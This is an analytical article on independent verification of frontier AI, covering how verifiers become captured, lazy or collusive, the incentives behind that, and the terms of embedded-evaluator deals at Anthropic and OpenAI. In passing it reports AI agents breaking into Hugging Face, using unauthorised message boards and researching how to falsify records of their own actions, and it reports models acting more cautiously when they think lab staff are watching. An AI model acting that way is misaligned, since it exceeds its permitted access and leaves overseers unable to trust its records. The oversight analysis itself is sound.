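# Independent verification of AI systems: how verifiers become captured, lazy or collusive, and what can prevent it

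## What independent verification is and how it can fail

In independent verification of AI, an outsider checks an AI system, or the company behind it, and reports the result to people who cannot repeat the check themselves. The verifier is the person, organisation or AI system that checks and reports. The auditee is the developer or deployer whose system or practices the verifier checks. The relying party is whoever acts on the report without repeating the check, such as a customer, insurer, regulator or the public.

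Relying parties can see very little for themselves. AI companies keep many safety details confidential, some for good reason, and only experts can interpret them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more information would not be enough, and that a company's own tests cannot fill the gap because the company also gains from a quick release. Several of them work for organisations that perform outside assessments, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The relying party usually receives a short report. A favourable report on a system that does not meet the standard, called a false pass, looks the same as a deserved one.

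People in the field use "verification", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely. Brundage and colleagues reserve "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power a company used in training. They use "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a system or organisation, and "audit" for systematically examining an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims. Independent verification in the broad sense includes all three, provided that someone other than the organisation being checked does the work.

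### The kinds of verifier

Third-party evaluators test the AI systems themselves. They usually give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some tests measure what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology, while others look for behaviour nobody asked for, such as lying. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a prominent nonprofit evaluator, and SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology.

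Auditors examine an AI company's models and the company itself, including its security, its records and how it makes decisions about safety. Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) at the end of 2025. However, they counted METR's review of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

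Certification bodies issue certificates of conformity with a standard. Accreditation is a higher body's formal recognition that a verifier is competent and impartial. A commercial market for such services already exists. Desai (2026), who writes about AI auditing in *Schellman CEO*, heads a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance.

Governments also run verifiers, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues still want private auditors to do most of the auditing, under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to recruit and retain specialists and to keep pace with the industry, while a purely private market would lack minimum standards and penalties for negligent audits. The shortage of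 specialists also affects private verifiers. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with continuing access to its systems and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that frontier companies take in such evaluators. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, called the setup a recipe for "cultural capture".

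AI agents also check other AI agents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and they acknowledged in their report that such agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, added that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Both remarks appear in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a critical article from a magazine whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

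The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, distinguishes three jobs that an outside assessor can do for a developer, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In confirmation, the assessor examines the developer's own tests, perhaps by rerunning them or by asking whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon. In robustness work, the assessor applies methods of its own choosing. In supplementation, the assessor lends the developer expertise or extra hands. That may well make a system safer, but it gives the relying party no second opinion, because the assessor has joined the developer's own effort. Brundage and colleagues found that many developers leave the methods, and sometimes even the evaluator's name, out of their release reports, so readers often cannot tell which job the assessor did.

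### Independence of mind and in appearance

The usual definition of independence comes from financial auditing. The code of ethics of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) divides it into two parts. Independence of mind means that an accountant can reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding any circumstance that would probably lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt the accountant's integrity, objectivity or scepticism.

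The imagined outsider need not be an accountant but knows enough to assess the accountant's conclusions impartially. This person weighs every relevant fact that the accountant knows or could reasonably be expected to know, so a tie counts even if the verifier hides it from the public.

A verifier can have one kind of independence without the other. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced an embedded evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also works with a different part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and NPR found no mention of the potential conflict in either company's press release. This gives an informed outsider reason to wonder whether an Accenture evaluator would hide a fault, though it doesn't prove that one would. Conversely, a verifier with no visible ties may still be biased without knowing it. IESBA warns accountants about unconscious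 biases such as groupthink and the tendency to trust the output of automated systems over contrary evidence.

Neither kind of independence guarantees a good check, because a verifier who owes the auditee nothing can still be careless or lack the skill to find what is wrong.

### Finding a fault and reporting it

The economist Linda DeAngelo combined skill and independence in a single measure. For DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, audit quality is the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it. Carried over to AI, with "fault" in place of "breach", the definition is a product of two factors:

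Quality = (probability of finding a fault) × (probability of reporting a fault once found)

DeAngelo's definition of audit quality is one of the two most cited, according to *Measuring audit quality* by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng. The other, by DeFond and Zhang, equates higher audit quality with greater assurance that a company's financial reporting is good. DeAngelo's is more useful for diagnosis because it distinguishes a verifier who does not know about a fault from one who knows and keeps quiet.

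DeAngelo argued that large audit firms deliver higher quality because they have more to lose, since a firm caught cheating for one client may lose its other clients too. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing*, replied that the connection between what a firm has to lose and its probability of discovering a breach was very vague. They had a point, because fear of exposure gives a firm good reason to report a known fault, and may also make it look harder, but doesn't give it the skill to find a fault that is difficult to see.

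Four kinds of failure recur among verifiers, and they act on different parts of the product:

- Rubber-stamping, or laziness, is approving without doing the work that would reveal a fault. It lowers the probability of finding.
- Correlated error occurs when two checkers miss the same faults more often than chance predicts, with no intent on either side. It also lowers the probability of finding. If a verifier uses much the same tests as the developer, the faults that survived the developer's tests are likely to survive the verifier's.
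- Capture occurs when a verifier's judgement bends towards the auditee's interests because it depends on the auditee for money, access, staff or standing. It lowers the probability of reporting.
- Collusion is coordination on a false pass, by explicit deal or by mutual understanding, between verifier and auditee or among several verifiers. It can lower both probabilities, since the parties may agree on where nobody will look as well as on what nobody will mention.

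A verifier can also miss faults through no failing of its own. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. The model's own behaviour can also hide faults. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to, and that they tended to answer AI lab employees more cautiously. The effects were small on average, Krywko notes, but a verifier will find fewer faults if a model behaves better during testing than it normally does.

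### An example with 100 systems

These failures are hard to tell apart from outside, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 AI systems are submitted for verification, 20 of them are faulty, and no verifier ever fails a sound system.

A diligent verifier examines all 100 systems, finds 16 of the 20 faulty ones (80%) and reports every one it finds. It passes the other 84 systems, of which 4 are faulty (4.8%). A captured verifier does the same work and finds the same 16 faulty systems, but reports only a quarter of them. It fails 4 systems and passes 96, of which 16 are faulty (16.7%).

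A lazy verifier examines only a quarter of the systems, passes the rest unexamined, and reports every fault it finds. On average, 5 of the 25 systems it examines are faulty. It finds and reports 4 of these, so it too passes 96 systems, 16 of them faulty. A colluding verifier can produce the same result by combining the two behaviors, for example by examining half of the systems and reporting half of the faults it finds.

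| Verifier | Systems examined | Faulty systems found | Faulty systems reported | Systems passed | Faulty among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent | 100 | 16 | 16 | 84 | 4 (4.8%) |
| Captured | 100 | 16 | 4 | 96 | 16 (16.7%) |
| Lazy | 25 | 4 | 4 | 96 | 16 (16.7%) |
| Colluding | 50 | 8 | 4 | 96 | 16 (16.7%) |

In DeAngelo's terms, the diligent verifier's quality is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The captured verifier's is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and the lazy verifier's is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. With no verification, a customer who picked a system at random would get a faulty one 20% of the time. A pass from the diligent verifier cuts that risk to under 5%. A pass from any of the others leaves it at almost 17%, so the customer has learned very little.

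A relying party cannot even tell from the pass rate that something is wrong. If only 5 of the 100 systems had been faulty, a diligent verifier would have found 4 of them and passed the other 96, including one faulty system. To distinguish this case from the bad ones, the relying party would need to know how many systems were faulty to begin with, which is usually what it hoped to learn from the verifier.

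The captured verifier's files contain 12 faults that it found but did not report, while the lazy verifier has no files on 75 systems. They therefore need different remedies. More testing time would not fix the captured verifier, which already finds as many faults as the diligent one. Making the lazy verifier independent of the auditee would not by itself make it examine those 75 systems.

### Who checks frontier AI systems today

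Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom has pushed for legislation on independent verification, told NPR in late September 2026 that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. According to Brundage and colleagues, most of them had the same access as ordinary users at the end of 2025, and their assessments were one-off, even though companies kept changing the systems.

Some verifiers have since moved closer to the systems they check. In November 2026, after Anthropic's agreement with Accenture, OpenAI named four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest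 run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so much of its work is closer to supplementation than to an independent check. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports safety researchers' complaints that the assessors' access fell well short of what OpenAI had promised.

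Very little of this checking is compulsory. NPR reported in late September that no law required third-party evaluation of frontier models and that the European Union's AI Act only recommended it. An Illinois law will require audits from 2028. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the US federal government has kept to self-regulation. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six large companies have agreed under the voluntary White House Accord to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026.

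In most cases, AI companies still decide whether anyone checks their systems, and on what terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

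## How a verifier comes to depend on the firm it checks

A verifier depends on the firm it checks when that firm controls something the verifier needs, which in a commercial market is usually money. The firm chooses the verifier, pays it and decides whether to hire it again, so a verifier that reports a fault may lose a client.

### What honesty costs

Suppose a verifier has found a fault and cares only about money. If it reports the fault, the client may dismiss it. If it issues a false pass, it keeps the client but risks exposure, perhaps after an accident, a lawsuit or a second check. Let q be the probability that someone later exposes the false pass, and let L be what exposure would cost the verifier in lost clients, fines and damages. The false pass pays if

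(probability of dismissal) × (yearly fee) × (years of business) > q × L

As a baseline, suppose a client pays its verifier $500,000 a year and would normally stay for five years, so its business is worth $2.5 million. All figures in this example are invented. If the verifier reports the fault, it has a 60% chance of being dismissed, for an expected loss of $1.5 million. If it keeps quiet, it has a 5% chance (q) of being exposed and losing $20 million (L), for an expected loss (qL) of $1 million. On average, the verifier is $500,000 better off keeping quiet. Reporting is more profitable only if q exceeds 7.5%, because 7.5% of $20 million is $1.5 million.

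Honesty also becomes more profitable for the verifier if L exceeds $30 million while q stays at 5%, or if the chance of dismissal falls below 40% while q and L stay the same. A back-check, which is a second, independent check of a random sample of a verifier's work, raises q. Taking the choice of verifier away from the auditee lowers the chance of dismissal, and researchers tried this with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

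The calculation counts the whole fee as a gain. That is roughly right for a small firm whose specialists would otherwise have nothing to do, but a verifier that can easily move its staff to another client loses only the profit. If profit is a fifth of the fee, the amount at stake falls to $300,000, and honesty is more profitable once q exceeds 1.5%. A verifier with plenty of other work is therefore much harder to tempt than one that depends on a single large client.

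Many verifiers would report a fault even at a loss. The inequality measures the pressure on them and doesn't predict what any particular person will do.

### Whether reputation keeps large verifiers honest

The usual reply, which is DeAngelo's argument for large audit firms, is that a verifier's reputation is worth more than any one client. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose each client is worth $2.5 million and exposure would drive away half of the verifier's other clients. A verifier with 4 clients would then lose $3.75 million if exposed. At q = 5%, the expected cost is less than $190,000, far below the $1.5 million it would risk by being honest. A verifier with 40 clients would lose almost $49 million, for an expected cost of about $2.4 million, so honesty pays. The break-even point is 25 clients.

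Frontier AI has far fewer than 25 clients of that size. Only six companies signed the White House Accord, so a verifier that specialises in frontier models can't spread its risk as an accounting firm does. A large consultancy can, but it may also sell the AI company other services or market the company's products, in which case losing the client would cost it more than the verification fee.

A verifier with a great deal to lose can still give a false pass. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, well under 1% of its worldwide revenue. By DeAngelo's reasoning, it should have been quick to give up Enron to protect the rest of its business. Andersen approved Enron's accounts anyway, and collapsed in 2002 after the fraud came out. Its clients left, so its reputation was as valuable as the theory supposes. However, the partners who handled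 Enron in Houston had much more to lose from Enron's departure than the firm as a whole did, and they made the day-to-day judgements. Andersen is only one case, and nobody can count the false passes that reputation prevented elsewhere.

Credit ratings provide broader evidence. Companies pay the agencies that rate their debt, and two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, long dominated the business. As a third agency, Fitch, grew, the two incumbents' ratings went up and became worse at predicting which borrowers would default (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). One plausible explanation is that a good reputation earns an agency less when competitors take more of the future business, which means a smaller L.

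### Shopping for a favourable report

Competition also allows opinion shopping, in which a company approaches several verifiers and uses only the most favourable report. This works even if every verifier is honest and careful. If each one wrongly passes a faulty system 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that five verifiers all catch the fault is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A company with a faulty system that tries five verifiers therefore gets at least one pass 41% of the time. With ten verifiers, this rises to 65%.

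Letting companies try several verifiers does considerable harm to the customers who rely on the reports. Suppose again that 20 of 100 systems are faulty and that verifiers never fail a sound one. If each company goes to a single verifier, about 2 of the 82 systems that pass are faulty, or 2.4%. If each company may try five, about 8 of the 88 that pass are faulty, or 9.3%. In both cases the customer sees one favourable report from a competent verifier. A public register of every verifier a company had hired would reveal the four unfavourable reports behind the one it published.

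Opinion shopping works only if the verifiers make different mistakes. If all five missed the same faults, the company's chance of passing would stay at 10% however many it tried. Different mistakes are normally an advantage, because a relying party that saw all five reports could be confident that at least one verifier had caught the fault.

The world has only a few dozen evaluators, so a frontier developer would struggle to find five able to do the same demanding test. It can still choose a sympathetic one at the outset. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that experts have raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, which select their own reviewers. Shopping around is easier for certificates, because many bodies certify against the same standard.

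When customers can choose their verifier, lenient verifiers win business from strict ones. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) found signs of this in New York State, where private garages test vehicle emissions on the state's behalf. An inspector can cheat to help a customer, for example by testing a clean car in place of a dirty one. Across 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities, garages with more competitors nearby had considerably higher pass rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Because the state restricted prices, garages had little scope to compete by charging less, and some new entrants appear to have used leniency to establish themselves.

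The study was observational, and districts with many garages may differ from those with few in other ways, such as the age of their cars. But strict garages lose customers whose cars they fail, which makes the competitive explanation more convincing. AI developers can't switch evaluators as easily as drivers can switch garages. However, many AI evaluators charge nothing, so they can't compete on price, and a developer may well prefer the one that causes the least trouble.

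### Bias that the verifier does not notice

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2006) argues that most bias among auditors is unconscious, unlike the cheating of an inspector who knowingly tests the wrong car. In its theory of "moral seduction", professionals drift towards their clients' point of view through many small judgements, each of which seems reasonable at the time.

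The theory draws on experiments that Bazerman and Moore described with George Loewenstein in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). In one, students read identical information about a fictional company for sale. Each played the buyer, the seller or an auditor working for one of them. The experimenters then asked the auditors for their private estimates of the company's true value, and offered them money for coming close to the estimate of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates that averaged 30% higher than those of the buyers' auditors. They had nobody to please, but they had already come to see the company as their client did.

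A second experiment used 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm. Each judged five ambiguous pieces of accounting. Half imagined that the company that produced the accounts had hired them, and the other half imagined working for a different company that did business with it. The first group was on average 30% more likely to find that the accounts complied with accounting rules, even though the client was imaginary and no money changed hands.

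The cases were hypothetical and chosen for their ambiguity, and the auditors had no colleagues to review their work and no lawsuit to fear. Real audits have these protections, but they also involve real fees and years of acquaintance, which probably strengthen the effect. AI evaluation also involves plenty of ambiguity. For example, if a model gives a false answer during a test, an evaluator has to decide whether it made a mistake or meant to deceive.

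Unnoticed bias limits what penalties can achieve. A higher q or L deters a verifier who knows about a fault and is thinking of hiding it, but has much less effect on one who sincerely believes there is no fault.

### Dependence without fees

Several of the best-known AI evaluators charge no fee, so an AI company cannot pressure them by threatening to withhold one. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for its evaluation work, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (the units in which companies meter model use). In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

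The company could still withhold access. An evaluator of frontier AI needs non-public models, confidential records and staff who can explain both, and only the company can provide them. Access also gives an evaluator standing with donors, journalists and future recruits. In the fee inequality, the value of continued access replaces the fee, and for a small organisation access may be worth more than a fee.

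Even governments rely on developers' cooperation. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert effort, found a universal jailbreak, meaning a general method for getting round them. OpenAI said it had since dealt with the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version. The public therefore had only the company's word that the problem was solved. Even without asking an evaluator to hide anything, a developer can also limit what it finds by allowing it little time, as with the four days that SecureBio had for Astra.

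Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. Some secrecy is legitimate, because competitors could use details of a model's training and criminals could use details of its weaknesses. But readers often need the same details to judge the risk. If the contract defines "confidential" broadly enough, the company has something close to a veto over what the evaluator publishes.

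People also move between evaluators and AI companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. Such moves give evaluators skills they would struggle to get elsewhere, and someone who helped build a system may know where to look for its faults. But an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company being evaluated, or still owns its shares, has a personal reason to be lenient. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts part of this point and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols that include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

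Measures against leaks can make a verifier more dependent on the firm it checks. One proposal under discussion, according to Reuters, would prevent an evaluator embedded at one AI company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also leave the evaluator with only one company to rely on.

Evaluators who depend on a firm for access do sometimes criticize it. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of part of a risk report by Anthropic and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. In particular, METR considered a survey on how people used the model weak evidence because of its sample size and the way its questions were framed. METR then gained far deeper access, and in October and November it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report. This is good evidence that an evaluator can criticize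 a firm and keep its access. However, METR is well funded and Anthropic had publicly committed itself to outside review, so a smaller evaluator might not feel as safe.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved nearly all of these forms of dependence, and the investigators disclosed them in unusual detail. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe who invited them, what they could see and what OpenAI could remove.

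OpenAI invited the investigators and set the limits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another nonprofit. In the version of the report on METR's own site, Wijk and colleagues add that Greenblatt was contracting with METR, so Redwood's involvement was not an entirely separate check. The original plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July. OpenAI then invited the three back twice in August, for six days in total.

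OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had gone on since May, and the later part of their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of which closely resembled ones METR had already published as suitable for such an investigation. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The answer could shift some of the blame from the models to the test, but the question was fair, because an estimated 30 to 40% of the test's targets were impossible to break into in the way the instructions required.

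The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. The report could therefore establish much about what the agents did but very little about whether OpenAI was negligent.

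Within those limits, the investigators saw a great deal. They received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and some 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the models' raw reasoning, and they spoke at some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had locked away after the incident, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review such investigations and to be able to run the models and analyse the training data. The access in July and August fell short of that standard.

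A firm that supplies the evidence for its own audit can also choose what the verifier sees. For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators pointed out the gaps in their drafts, and OpenAI responded with a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They estimated from this that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This kind of check is worth copying because it lets the verifier measure part of what it would otherwise have to take on the firm's word.

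OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 extracts of the models' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after other comments from OpenAI. They stated at the top of the report that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

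The investigators took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits in six days. METR had just raised $71 million and could have paid for the computing itself, but a smaller nonprofit might have had to accept the credits or abandon the work. The credits also made the investigators dependent on OpenAI's tools. The investigators ran much of their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and acknowledged that they couldn't rule out dishonesty in its analysis.

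In a footnote, the investigators disclosed that METR's work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

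This is a first-hand admission of pressure towards capture. Readers can't tell which judgement calls changed or how much milder the wording became. Still, the report included findings unflattering to OpenAI, such as that about 700 of its agents took part in an attack on another company and that the agents researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. The disclosure also lets readers treat the report's tone with more caution than its counts of messages and agents, which are harder to soften.

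### The embedded-evaluator commitments

Embedded evaluators are meant to remedy the lack of time and access. Amodei's proposal of 12 September 2026 called for access comparable to an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to providing it. He said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day, and the company said soon afterwards that assessors should have "editorial independence". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published on 22 September include time for the developer to fix problems before publication. Computer security researchers often allow such a delay because publishing an unfixed weakness helps attackers, but the delay also gives a company time to prepare its defence.

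The terms discussed in the negotiations that followed were less generous than the pledges. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. One of the two people said Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October.

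A week later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun work with roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and its models' architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material. These terms appear in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are considerably better than METR's terms at OpenAI in August, when OpenAI could redact anything not already public.

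Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. It is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the third. SecureBio is in the first, though Anthropic said it would consider moving SecureBio up after the current review. An evaluator in the first tier has a strong reason to impress Anthropic, because Anthropic decides whether to promote it.

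Accenture is in a different position because Anthropic pays it directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter from a group of evaluators arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the Andersen case suggests that the potential losses to the people doing the evaluation and their managers matter more.

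OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside the company for four months. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. According to NPR, if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The team cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

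Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and approves the staff it sends. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it may complain to the committee directly. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

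| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with a list of pre-approved staff | Redactions of confidential information, and conditions on using what staff say |
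| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Redactions, and no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |

METR's new assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, within which METR sets its own priorities. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of the four assessors but complained that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying one of the assessors, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. A verifier has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with a company that might buy it, though Goodfire's refusal suggests some attachment to independence.

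OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, but Altman had promised employee-level access in September. Transluce plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

Access to staff also does little to help evaluators if the staff are afraid to talk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less, whatever the company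 intended.

### Knowledge and familiarity

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank examiner works for the government, and the bank can't send him away. The comparison is still useful because it illustrates the main danger of working inside the company being audited.

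METR's work at OpenAI shows the advantage of being inside the firm. Each return visit substantially deepened the investigators' understanding and led them to expand and revise the report. At first they did not even know that "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the agents' messages, was part of an agent's name. If they had left after the planned two days, their report would have been thinner and less accurate.

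An evaluator who shares an office with the audited firm's staff may come to see things as they do. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed so much. In his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), he described a culture of deference, in which staff hesitated to speak up and examiners became too close to the banks. One supervisor told him he had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. These examiners received no fees from the banks and could not lose access to them, so familiarity and internal culture must have caused much of the harm.

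We can compare the two arrangements using DeAngelo's measure, which multiplies the share of faults an evaluator finds by the share of those it reports. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a visiting evaluator finds 40% of the faults and reports 95% of those, or 38% overall. An embedded evaluator finds 80% but reports only 80% of those because it is a little too friendly with the firm, which makes 64% overall. Embedding is then much better despite the bias, and it stays better until the embedded evaluator reports fewer than 47.5% of the faults it finds. The case for embedding is therefore strong where outsiders see very little, as in frontier AI, but a badly captured insider can be worse than a visitor.

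Rotation is one way to keep inspectors from growing too close to the staff of the firm they check. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants and has traditionally limited a posting at one site to seven years. A posting of several years gives an inspector time to learn a complicated plant, and the replacement arrives with no friends there and no past judgements to defend. The drawback is that each new inspector has to learn the plant again. Financial auditors also have rotation and cooling-off rules.

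Stationing inspectors on site and rotating them does not ensure that they find serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity through the steel of the reactor vessel's head, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had built up over years, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors stationed at the plant.

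An AI company's evaluators need to rotate more often than a nuclear plant's inspectors. AI models and methods change within months, while a reactor stays much the same for decades, so an evaluator's technical knowledge goes out of date sooner and replacing the evaluator loses less of it. Personal ties to the company's staff fade more slowly. As another safeguard, Anthropic's arrangement with METR bars METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects from accessing the embedded team's work. METR could also have colleagues who have never worked at Anthropic review the team's conclusions before publication. These reviewers would know less about the company, but they would not have to work alongside its staff.

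## Why verifiers stop looking

A verifier with full access and no ties to the auditee still has to put effort into finding faults. That effort is hard to secure, because the relying party sees only the report. A contract can set the standard, the deadline and the length of the report, but it can't ensure that someone reads the thousandth log file closely. A verifier who spends six weeks testing a system and one who spends an afternoon filling in a template can both report that they found nothing wrong.

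Economists call this moral hazard, when one party pays for effort it can't observe and the other is tempted to skip it. An employer who can't watch a worker can often pay by results. That works poorly here, because a careful verifier and an idle one will both correctly pass a sound system. If the system is faulty, nobody can tell them apart unless someone discovers the fault later. Raising the fee doesn't solve the problem either, because the verifier is paid whether or not it looks.

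### The inspection game

Game theorists have studied this situation since the 1960s, when they used it to think about arms control. In the simplest version, a verifier either looks or passes the system unexamined. Looking costs c and always finds a fault if there is one, and the verifier then reports it. If the verifier passes a faulty system, it has a probability q of being exposed and losing L, as in the fee calculation above. Let f be the share of systems that are faulty. Not looking then costs the verifier f × q × L on average, so looking pays only if

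f > c / (qL)

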